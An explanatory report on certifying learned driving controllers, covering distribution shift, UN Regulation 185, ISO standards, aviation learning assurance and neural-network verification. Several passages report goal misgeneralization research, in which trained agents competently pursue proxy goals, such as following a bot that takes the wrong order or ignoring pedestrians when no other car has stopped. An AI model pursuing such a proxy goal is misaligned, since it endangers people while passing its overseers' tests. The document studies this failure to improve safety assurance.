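# Certifying learned controllers against distribution shift and proxy goals

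## Learned controllers and the two ways they fail after passing their tests

A learned controller, or policy, is a trained function that maps observations to actions. In a car, the observations are camera images, the car's own speed and sometimes laser-scanner readings. The actions are steering, throttle and brake commands, or a short planned path that simpler software then follows. Engineers choose a neural network and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts the network's weights (often millions or billions of numbers) until its actions score well. Because engineers do not write the rules that connect observations to actions, an inspector who wants to know how the car behaves at a pedestrian crossing cannot look up the rule in the code and has to rely on other evidence, mostly from tests.

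A learned controller can pass its tests and still fail in two ways. It may lose its competence when conditions differ from those of its training and testing. It may also remain fully competent but pursue a goal its designers did not want, one that coincided with the intended goal during training.

### How training produces a driver

Imitation learning starts from recordings of a competent driver. In its simplest form, behavioral cloning, the network learns to predict the driver's action at each moment from what the sensors recorded. Reinforcement learning needs no recordings. The controller acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called the reward; training then makes the actions that led to a high total reward more likely. The driver in *TerraTransfer* (2026), for instance, learns by self-play in simulated traffic, without expert demonstrations. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End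 Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey the field and find that imitation is still dominant and that reinforcement learning is most useful for what recordings don't provide well, such as practice in recovering from the controller's own errors.

Either method can produce an end-to-end driver. A conventional system chains separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, each with its own objective. An end-to-end system learns to turn sensor input into driving actions, with the final driving behavior as its target. Many such systems still contain intermediate maps of lanes, objects and free space, so the name is a little misleading. For anyone who has to approve the car, the more important change is that good driving no longer shows that each part works well. Guan and colleagues note that in a jointly trained system it may be unclear which component produced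 a good result, and that the network may rely on a shortcut, such as the car's own speed, while making little use of the camera.

### What approval involves

The controller is one part of an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while the system is active. The manufacturer states an operational design domain (ODD): the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system should work.

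Certification is formal confirmation, based on evidence, that a product meets stated requirements. Who confirms this varies by country. Under type approval, used in the European Union and many other places, a public authority approves a vehicle type before sale, and the manufacturer then builds vehicles that conform to it. Under self-certification, used in the United States, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the regulator can test them and order recalls afterwards. Either arrangement can include a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

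### What a pass rate measures

Every pass rate depends on a distribution. The test distribution is how often each situation occurs in testing; the deployment distribution is how often each occurs in use. Let f(s) be the chance that the controller fails in situation s, and D(s) the share of all situations that are of kind s. The failure rate under D is then

F(D) = Σ D(s) × f(s),

where the sum runs over all situations. A tester measures F for the test distribution, while other road users are exposed to F for the deployment distribution. The two can differ widely even though the controller, and with it f, has not changed at all. It is enough that the situations with a high f are rare in testing and common in use.

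Such a difference is a distribution shift. Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025) write in *L1-DRAC* that a central assumption of learning-based methods is that the two distributions are the same, and that this will seldom hold in real applications. The distributions can differ even when the controller stays inside its ODD, because an ODD lists the permissible conditions but does not fix how often each occurs.

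### Where the shift comes from

The most familiar source is a change in the surroundings. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measured its effect with pairs of routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a single alteration, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian or a parked car standing at an odd angle. All seven learned drivers did worse on the altered routes, with success rates falling by 11.5% to 31.8%. A hand-written program with access to the simulator's internal state, which the researchers had extended to cover the new scenes, lost only 1.8%, so the altered routes were still drivable. In one scene, a wall blocks the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road printed on it. The four stronger drivers, including one with a laser scanner, dropped from near-perfect scores to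 zero there. The researchers do not claim that these figures carry over to real streets.

Ordinary road hazards can be enough to cause failures. In *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated scenes with work zones, jaywalkers and hidden pedestrians. A driving controller that had scored 94.70 on a standard benchmark scored 39.95 on these scenes. Without matched pairs of scenes, however, some of that drop may only mean that the new scenes are harder.

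The vehicle's response to commands can also change while the surroundings look the same. Worn tires, a full load or an icy road alter how far the car travels after an identical brake command. According to *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), differences between simulated and real vehicle dynamics commonly degrade learned policies when they move onto a physical car. Training stores the dynamics implicitly in the network's weights, and *Beyond Planning* (2026) points out that engineers cannot recalibrate them there when the vehicle changes. In a hand-designed controller, they can update an estimate of tire friction. A common precaution is to vary the vehicle during training. *TerraTransfer* draws a new body length, between 3.5 and 5.5 meters, and new dynamics coefficients for each simulated vehicle at every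 restart. This does not guarantee that the controller will work on a vehicle outside the sampled range.

Finally, a controller partly determines its own input distribution, because each action affects what the sensors record next. Suppose a cloned driver picks a wrong action with probability at most ε at each step while it stays in situations the human expert visited. If errors stayed isolated, a drive of T steps would contain about Tε of them. But a single error may put the car in a situation the recordings do not cover, such as slightly too close to the curb, and every later step may then go wrong too. The first error can occur at any of the T steps and spoil up to T steps, so the worst case is T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 wrong steps instead of 0.1.

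*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) restates this known bound and gives braking as an example. In recordings, a driver who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so the network learns to repeat its last action. If it brakes by mistake, it then keeps braking. The bound is only a worst case, and plain cloning did very well on the standard benchmarks that Spencer and colleagues examined, which they took as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy.

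Tests on recordings can miss this kind of shift entirely and favor the worse controller. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reproduces an earlier comparison of two simulated drivers, identical except that one also received the car's past positions. The driver given past positions predicted unseen recordings better, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance (144.92 against 268.95) and averaged about twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied a great deal.

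### Lost skills, wrong goals and wrong rewards

A controller can fail in two ways under distribution shift, so knowing that a shift occurred does not identify what went wrong inside the controller. A capability failure is a loss of competence in new situations. In goal misgeneralization, the controller keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a proxy goal, even though the training reward was correct. A proxy goal is an objective that agreed with the intended goal in training.

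*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single agent. In training, the agent earned reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order, which it could find by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent competently got past every obstacle but was penalized repeatedly because it followed the bot, as if its goal were to follow its partner.

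Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) propose a formal test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper whose best-known agent ran past the coin it should have collected. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what the controller does. Then p_agt(τ) is the probability of τ averaged over reward functions that an agent might be optimizing, and p_dev(τ) is its probability averaged over policies that optimize nothing in particular. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if reward in the new setting is low and yet, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), meaning that the behavior earns little reward but looks purposeful. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally define as needing only quick tuning to do it well. They do not require that the network contain any representation of a goal.

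Both failures differ from a badly written reward, where the designers rewarded the wrong behavior and the system learned it. In *DriveZero* (2026), adding a reward for obeying traffic lights cut red-light violations from 3.88% to 2.03% but lowered all six of the tracked benchmark scores, because the benchmark does not count such violations. A car trained to maximize that benchmark score alone could therefore run red lights without having misgeneralized. Similarly, the driver in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) received no reward for its conduct toward pedestrians, and it yielded to 85% of those who were walking but only 39% of those who stood waiting. It had no correct pedestrian reward to generalize wrongly from. In practice the categories can overlap, since a system may have a flawed reward and also generalize badly from it, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic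 Risks* (2025) observes.

The distinction matters because the two failures have different remedies. More accurate perception and better prediction should reduce capability failures. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that the same improvements can be useless or harmful when the controller has the wrong goal, because it then plans more competently to achieve that goal.

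### An invented example: the crossing

In this invented example, a car is meant to stop for pedestrians at crossings. Its designers trained the controller on busy avenues, with a reward that correctly penalized every failure to yield. On those avenues, another car has nearly always stopped by the time a pedestrian steps out, and the controller has learned to stop where other cars have stopped. It detects pedestrians well, and its braking is excellent.

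The intended goal and the proxy call for the same action at almost every crossing. A distinguishing situation is one in which they call for different actions, and here that means a pedestrian and no stopped car. Assume for simplicity that no other kind of distinguishing situation arises, that the car fails in every one of these, and that it handles all other encounters correctly. In testing, 1 encounter in 1,000 has a pedestrian and no stopped car. On the quiet streets where the manufacturer deploys the car, 1 in 5 does. So:

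- failure rate in testing = 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.1%
- failure rate in use = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 20%

The car passes 99.9% of its test encounters but fails 200 times as often in use. The controller did not change between testing and use, and the quiet streets may lie well inside its ODD.

Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralization: training diverse enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that tracks the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. They also expect controllers to favor proxies that are easier to learn. The avenues meet both preconditions, and a stationary car is large and easy to recognize, so such a proxy is plausible. The closest precedent is an illustration by de Haan and colleagues, in which a cloned driver that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the dashboard's brake light is lit, rather than when a pedestrian appears.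 Spencer and colleagues blame limited data or a limited model rather than confusion about causes, but they agree that such drivers rely on the wrong cue.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a pedestrian in plain view can have little effect on a driving policy's plan. The researchers erased a pedestrian from real camera frames and compared the plans of six released policies with and without that person. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a meter of them. Putting the pedestrian back produced genuine avoidance in 15 of those cases, or 1.9%. The policies planned from recorded moments, often at speeds the researchers supplied, and the plans were never carried out, so the result does not show that these cars would hit people. It also does not show what the policies respond to instead.

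The invented car raises two questions for certification. The first is whether anything in an approval file can reveal, before deployment, that the car will fail in one crossing encounter in five. The second is whether certification can identify a proxy as the cause. This is hard because a log of 1,000 test encounters contains, on average, one failure, which a missed detection, a slow brake or an ill-judged reward would explain as well as a proxy would. An engineer who blamed a missed detection would improve the pedestrian detector, but the car would still drive through crossings whenever no other car had stopped.

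## What standards and vehicle approval rules ask for

A log of test encounters is one item in the file that a manufacturer assembles to get a car approved. On June 24, 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body through which governments set international vehicle rules, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) and UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26), which set out what else belongs in the file for automated driving systems. They are the first global rules for vehicles that perform the whole driving task themselves.

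### One set of requirements in two legal forms

The two texts share their technical content but differ in legal effect. R185 falls under a 1958 agreement among countries that mostly use type approval, including the EU members, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognize one another's approvals. GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the drafts, describes global technical regulations as non-binding templates that each country decides whether and how to write into its own law.

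R185 does not apply yet. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. R185 takes effect around January 30, 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, which means at least 13 of the 62. That many objections are unlikely. More than half of the parties took part in the June vote and all of those supported the regulation, according to the AFP report in The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The secretary of the working party responsible for R185 also expects it to take effect in January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier estimate of about a month after the vote.

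Both texts cover systems that drive without supervision inside a stated ODD, including those that hand control back to a person in some situations. Neither covers driver assistance, which a person has to supervise throughout.

### What goes into the file

The manufacturer must first have a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding, tracking and reducing hazards from development until the vehicles are retired. Internal and external auditors check it periodically. These audits examine the company more than the car, so they can confirm that engineers investigate every failed test but not, by themselves, that the engineers found the right explanation.

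The safety case is the central part of the file. Its claims, arguments and evidence must together show that the system is free from unreasonable risk, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's analysis. For the invented car, one claim might be that it yields to pedestrians at crossings. The evidence would be its 99.9% pass rate, and the argument would be that the tested crossings represent those it will meet in use. The argument is the weak part, because the pass rate can be correct even if the tested crossings are not representative.

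The description of the operational design domain (ODD) sets the limits within which the safety case has to hold. According to Sidley's account, this description must include geographic limits and other road users, but the account doesn't mention how often each condition occurs. A manufacturer could therefore describe quiet streets accurately and still draw nearly all its evidence from avenues.

The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Manufacturers must show that each test environment is credible. For a simulator, this means knowing how far its results hold for the real vehicle. The authority then judges whether the environments suit the claims. It may also ask for demonstrations or further tests to confirm what the manufacturer reported.

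After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft requires manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences to the authorities and requires each vehicle to have a data recorder. The manufacturer should use the results to revise its list of hazards.

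### Judgment instead of pass marks

Most of these requirements concern how a manufacturer argues that a vehicle is safe. In March 2026 Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogs and summarizes vehicle-regulation documents, reproduces the session report in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

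The performance requirements are general. The automated driving system (ADS) must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Sidley, the January draft requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" but sets no quantitative thresholds.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires the car to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses its lane in plain view at up to 5 km/h. An inspector can test this with a moving dummy and record whether the car hits it.

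A good reason not to base the whole approval on such tests is that a fixed test measures the failure chance f(s) for only a handful of situations s, and a manufacturer can tune its controller to exactly those. A safety case has to cover everything in the ODD, which is the right scope for a controller that may fail under distribution shift. But a general duty to avoid collisions doesn't specify how many crossings a reviewer should examine or with what surrounding traffic, so much depends on who does the review and how well.

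The new texts also don't fully settle how an authority should assess compliance. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a British paper from September 2026, some requirements in R185 have no specific assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. The paper raises the options of aligning the assessment section with the rest, simplifying it or removing it. A European Commission paper from the same round of meetings lists the testing of safety cases for suitability among the items that need more work.

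A guidance document should help with some of this. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the version of November 13, 2026 covers the evidence a manufacturer should supply, the structure of the safety case, test environments, monitoring after deployment, and driving in normal, critical and failure situations. It is meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently, but it cannot add to them. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an earlier draft that explains the requirements "without introducing new obligations".

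R185 could also be in force for about two months before its official guidance exists. The World Forum had the guidance on its November agenda as an informal paper, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for possible adoption.

### Learned controllers under technology-neutral rules

Siddartha Khastgir, who heads safe-autonomy research at Warwick Manufacturing Group, calls the new regulation technology neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). The requirements apply to the driving system as a whole, whether it runs on hand-written rules or a neural network. In December 2025, the associations of vehicle and parts manufacturers submitted a clarification of the statement on the use of artificial intelligence in the draft of GTR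 26, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025).

Because the rules are technology-neutral, they do not go out of date each time methods change, and manufacturers cannot claim an exemption for opaque software. But requirements written for any kind of system may be too weak for a learned one, because reviewers cannot look up the rule that governs its braking.

Japan took up this difficulty in a paper for the drafting group's meeting in Sydney in October 2026. As GlobalAutoRegs summarizes it, the paper credits end-to-end systems with flexible responses to traffic and lower deployment costs, because they depend less on high-definition maps. It then raises three concerns:

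- Investigators have little insight into how the system reaches its decisions.
- They may have trouble reproducing a behavior.
- After an accident, they may be unable to establish the root cause.

Japan asks the group to identify the issues and discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own provisions before drafting amendments. It does not yet propose a requirement. The concern about root causes is the most relevant to the crossing car, because the car's one failure in testing has several possible explanations.

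Three weeks later, the Netherlands suggested a different approach in a presentation to a UN group on artificial intelligence in vehicles. Manufacturers would run an AI management system with procedures for data, model development, verification, change control and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid product-specific AI tests and the need to reapprove a vehicle after each model update.

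That last feature deserves some suspicion because retraining can alter a network's behavior in situations unrelated to the update, since the same weights serve all of them. An update that improves highway merging could, in principle, also change what makes the car stop at a crossing. If no authority looks at the car again, only the manufacturer's own repeat tests could catch the change, and those would probably use the same avenues as before.

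Neither idea will become law soon. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the drafting group's request for a second phase of work, the group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. The first session of this phase is scheduled for The Hague on December 7–11, 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agenda includes reports on driving performance and on safety-case provisions.

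### What the industry standards add

The UN rules set out what manufacturers must establish in the file. Manufacturers turn to technical standards for much of the engineering detail. Most of these standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic equipment, such as a camera that stops sending images. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the vehicle is exposed to it and how well people can control it, and the rating determines how strict the development process must be. The crossing car has no such malfunction, because its camera, computer and brakes all work as built and its network computes the function that training gave it.

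ISO 21448 (2022), on the safety of the intended functionality, fills that gap. It covers hazards that arise without any fault because the system's specification or performance is inadequate. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers have to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. A quiet crossing where the car fails to stop would be an unknown hazardous scenario until somebody tests it.

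ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both standards to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is organized around the safety case. It lists many topics that the case must address and calls for independent assessment, but sets no pass marks for driving.

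| Standard | Training data | Unknown hazards | Change after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | No dedicated requirements for learned functions | Covers hazards from malfunctions only | Impact analysis before a change; field monitoring |
| ISO 21448 | Advice on machine learning, without a full data process | A search for unknown hazardous scenarios, with an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | Field monitoring and renewed analysis when new hazards appear |
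| ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements for data sets, from specification and collection to verification and upkeep | Analysis of errors and weaknesses in the AI component | Monitoring in operation and renewed assurance after changes |
| UL 4600 | An argument that the data suit the intended use | An argument about what the developers may have missed, with indicators to detect surprises | An updated safety case |

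The data requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 come closest to addressing the crossing car's weakness, because the car's recordings contain hardly any pedestrians without a stopped car nearby. Whether a review of the data set would reveal this gap depends on how engineers label the recordings. If the labels cover only pedestrians, weather and lighting, the set may look well balanced. To find the gap, a reviewer would have to count pedestrians with and without a stopped car nearby separately.

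### The comparison with aviation

Aviation authorities have gone further into the training process. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so through "learning assurance", set out in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, whose second issue appeared in 2024. Assurance for conventional aviation software relies on engineers tracing each piece of code to the requirement it fulfills. This method does not work for a trained network, because nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement.

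Learning assurance replaces the missing links with evidence about how the network was built. The applicant defines the conditions in which the learned component will operate, then shows that the data are complete and representative for those conditions. The applicant also documents the training process and checks the trained model on data kept apart from training. After engineers convert the model into the form that runs on the aircraft, it is checked again because the conversion can change its outputs. EASA also has objectives for explainability, which concern how well engineers and investigators can understand how the model arrived at an output.

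For the crossing car, requiring complete data would matter more than requiring only representative data. A representative sample of busy avenues will still contain only 1 distinguishing encounter in 1,000, and it is incomplete if the ODD includes quiet streets.

The comparison has limits because Levels 1 and 2 in EASA's scheme cover systems that assist people or work with them, whereas a driverless car is closer to the more autonomous Level 3. Two aviation standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a process standard for machine learning, designated ARP6983 and ED-324. The standard initially focuses on models that stop learning before they enter service.

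### Who reads the safety case

A safety case that no outsider examines is a self-attestation, however well organized it is. The manufacturer knows the system best and has the strongest interest in a favorable conclusion. How serious this problem is depends largely on the country.

Under R185, a type-approval authority reviews the safety case before the vehicle goes on sale. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) had already set out an EU approval procedure for fully automated vehicles. China published a mandatory national standard on July 30, 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative had said in January that the national rules would build on the draft of GTR 26 and add more detailed provisions.

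The United States has no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A safety case fits poorly into that arrangement because federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, so that a manufacturer can run the test and know whether it complies. Two competent reviewers might disagree about whether a system is "free from unreasonable risk." Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, but expects the text to influence what American regulators regard as credible evidence.

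The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, has so far asked for public comment. In January 2026, NHTSA asked in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) whether the draft's requirements were feasible, would improve safety or conflicted with existing US standards. On July 31 it opened a second consultation on updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the possible chapters include safety management, the safety case, work zones and advanced test methods. Comments close on July 31, 2027, at the earliest. The finished guidance will still be voluntary, so a manufacturer will be able to sell an automated car without any federal official having read a safety case for it.

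The manufacturers' international association, OICA, praised the UN approach in March for bridging the two certification regimes. Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party, told AFP that getting all the large markets to agree had involved no compromise on safety. That may be true of the requirements, but the same requirement protects people less where nobody outside the company checks whether the manufacturer has met it. Recalls can fix problems there, but only after the cars are on the road.

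One weakness of type approval is that, under mutual recognition, a single authority's review can open many markets. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Switzerland asked whether certain powers of approval authorities in the draft would extend to countries that merely receive an approved vehicle, and the British representative answered that they would apply only to the authority granting the approval. If that authority overlooks the quiet crossings, other authorities may have no reason to check them.

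The reviewer may not get all the information. The British government and its Vehicle Certification Agency have considered approving a driving system as a separate unit, which its supplier could then sell to several car manufacturers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the benefits they see include independent audits, and the difficulties include unclear legal responsibility and the possibility that a company withholds information. For a learned controller, the supplier would hold the training data, and the vehicle manufacturer might know only the test results.

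### The crossing car's approval file: the author's analysis

No authority has ruled on a case like the invented crossing car, so this application of the rules is the author's own reading. The car clearly violates R185, which requires compliance with traffic law, because it drives past a pedestrian who has the right of way. The important question is whether preparing or reviewing the file would reveal this failure before the car goes on sale.

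No provision described above specifically requires a test with a pedestrian and no stopped car. The closest requirement concerns scenario coverage. Regulators audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to make sure that it includes reasonably foreseeable conditions. A person waiting to cross a quiet street is clearly foreseeable, so an auditor who noticed that the evidence lacked this scene would have good grounds to insist on it.

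But the auditor has to notice when the tests leave out a combination of conditions that matters. The session report from May 2026 mentions a table in Annex 5 of the draft regulation that lists the behavior of pedestrians, cyclists and animals. Suppose the manufacturer tests every pedestrian behavior in such a table on busy avenues, and the car passes each test. The car still fails when a pedestrian is present and no other car has stopped, and a list of pedestrian behaviors doesn't by itself require a test of that combination.

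A few test scenes can cover every pair of conditions. Suppose an engineer describes a crossing scene by 20 yes-or-no features, such as rain, darkness, a pedestrian and a stopped car. That gives 2²⁰ possible scenes, about a million, which is too many to stage on a track. But the features form only 190 pairs with four combinations each, or 760 in total, and eight suitably chosen scenes can include them all. One of these combinations is a pedestrian with no stopped car. The method ensures this combination is tested only if "another car has stopped" is among the 20 features. An engineer who doesn't already suspect the proxy may see no reason to list it, because the presence of another car has no bearing on the duty to yield.

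The authority's own tests may do better, depending on where it holds them. If an inspector observes ten crossing encounters on avenues like those in the manufacturer's tests, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. For ten encounters on the quiet streets, the chance is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An afternoon of testing there would probably expose a fault that rarely appeared in 1,000 encounters on the avenues. A test with a dummy pedestrian on an empty track would expose it at the first attempt, because no other car would be there to stop for the pedestrian. The authority may ask for such a test, but the published accounts of the rules include no requirement to do so.

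The other parts of the file would help less. A credibility review could confirm that the simulator reproduces the avenues perfectly, but that would not help with the streets the simulator leaves out. An audit of the safety management system would find that engineers had investigated the single failure in the log, recorded it as a missed detection and improved the detector, which would look like good practice.

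Monitoring after sale would have far more failures to detect. A car that has 50 crossing encounters a day on the quiet streets would fail in about ten of them. But most pedestrians will step back when a car doesn't slow down, and an encounter without a crash may not count as a critical or significant occurrence. Near-miss indicators could catch some of these encounters. A European Commission study, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, tested several on a data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance headway was best at separating crashes from normal driving, with an area under the curve of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision reached 0.832. Headway is normally the gap to the vehicle ahead, so it would be of little use at a crossing with no vehicle ahead. Time to collision could work there if the car's software computes it for pedestrians.

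Suppose one of these routes reveals the failure. The manufacturer adds recordings from quiet streets, retrains the network and repeats the tests, and the car now stops. The repaired file would look the same whether the car had learned to stop for pedestrians or to stop wherever someone stands close to a painted crossing. In the second case, a pedestrian at an unmarked crossing would be unprotected.

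The requirements described here cover whether the car behaves safely, whether the tests and data cover the ODD, and whether the company manages its hazards. None requires a manufacturer to provide evidence of which goal its controller has learned. EASA's explainability objectives and Japan's concern about root causes come closest, since both involve the reasons for a system's behavior. Japan's paper could still lead to a requirement for such evidence in the second phase of the UN work. The requirement's drafters would then have to decide what a manufacturer could submit as proof.

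## Mathematical guarantees and the assumptions that a shift breaks

A mathematical proof is the strongest evidence a manufacturer could submit. It can cover every input in a stated set, whereas tests cover only the encounters that somebody drove or simulated. But a proof needs a specification, which is a precise statement of the property it establishes, and assumptions about the car and its surroundings. A distribution shift can make those assumptions false even though the proof remains logically valid.

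### How a tool proves a property of a network

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed mathematical function. An engineer gives a verification tool a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. The tool then proves that the network's output meets the condition for every input in the set, finds an input for which it doesn't (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

A toy version of the crossing car's network shows the steps. Instead of camera images it receives two numbers between 0 and 1: p, which is high when a pedestrian is at the crossing, and c, which is high when another car has stopped there. It has two hidden neurons, y₁ and y₂, and one output:

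- y₁ = max(0, p + c − 1)
- y₂ = max(0, c − p)
- braking = y₁ + y₂

Suppose the specification requires braking of at least 0.5 whenever p is between 0.9 and 1 and c is between 0.8 and 1. The tool passes these ranges through the network layer by layer. The sum p + c − 1 is between 0.7 and 1, and so is y₁. The difference c − p is between −0.2 and 0.1, so y₂ is between 0 and 0.1. Braking is therefore between 0.7 and 1.1, which proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

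If c can take any value from 0 to 1, the same steps put braking between 0 and 1.1, which is no longer enough for a proof. A search soon finds the counterexample p = 1, c = 0, where braking is 0. This is the crossing car's flaw, since it doesn't brake for a pedestrian in plain view when there is no stopped car.

The upper limit of 1.1 is too high, since braking never exceeds 1. The calculation combines the first neuron's peak, at p = 1, with the second's, at p = 0.9, although p cannot be both. If the specification also capped braking at 1.05, the tool could not prove at first that the network meets it. It would split the set into p from 0.9 to 0.95 and p from 0.95 to 1, and in each half the limit drops to 1.05, which completes the proof. Most leading tools combine bounds with splitting in this way. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network, which is probably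 unavoidable in the worst case because the problem is NP-complete.

### From ACAS Xu to the current tools

The standard early example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had compressed its very large lookup table into 45 small networks. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, such as a strong left turn. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One property was that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They proved some properties and found counterexamples to others.

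ACAS Xu suits verification because each of its five inputs has a physical meaning, so an engineer can write "straight ahead and approaching" as a range for each input.

The same networks are still among the benchmarks that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools took part. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which runs the bounding and splitting on graphics processors. The networks now vary enormously in size:

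| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advises an aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | Classify small images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| LinearizeNN | Steers a taxiing aircraft from generated images | 203,000 | 4 |
| Traffic signs | Recognizes road signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifies large images | 138 million | about 150,000 |

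The table lists the networks that the tools attempted to verify, whether or not any tool proved the properties. Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty, because some of the 18 VGGNet16 problems let only a single pixel vary. The α,β-CROWN team chose shallow, narrow vision transformers because transformers are so hard to verify. The two models classify only about 60% of images correctly, and the property covers changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness range in each pixel value.

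For a driving network, writing the specification is harder than dealing with the network's size. In the toy network, "a pedestrian and no stopped car" was a range for p and a range for c. Nobody can describe that scene to a camera-based network as a range for each pixel, because a pedestrian may appear anywhere, in any clothes and any light. Engineers can specify small changes to a recorded image, but those changes are too small to remove a stopped car from it.

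One possible way around this is to join an image generator to the controller, as the LinearizeNN benchmark does, so that the inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A tool can then analyze the controller's behavior on every image the generator can produce. For the crossing car, this would work only if the generator could produce images of a crossing with a pedestrian and no stopped car. A generator trained on the avenue recordings might hardly ever produce such an image, and the proof would then have the same gap as the test data.

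Reviewers would also have to trust the verification tool. Ladner and colleagues give competing tools 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, which reflects how harmful a false proof would be. The developers of the runner-up, vibecheck, built it in two months with an AI coding agent, and another entrant lost points because a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while the network in the car rounds its calculations, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof can fail when the car is driven.

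### Proofs about a whole drive

When a network drives a car, each command moves the car and changes the sensor readings that the network uses for its next command. Reachability analysis accounts for this loop. It starts with a set of possible positions and speeds and bounds the commands the network could give anywhere in that set. It then uses the equations of motion to compute a set containing every state the car could be in one step later. It repeats this for each step and checks whether any of the sets touches a forbidden region.

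*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 problems. One problem is a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. Its car starts 79 to 100 meters behind another at about 30 meters per second, and each car's starting speed varies by only 0.2 meters per second. The car in front brakes gently, and for five seconds the gap must stay above 10 meters plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. A proof would cover every case within these ranges, but not a leading car that brakes twice as hard or a pedestrian who steps out between the two cars.

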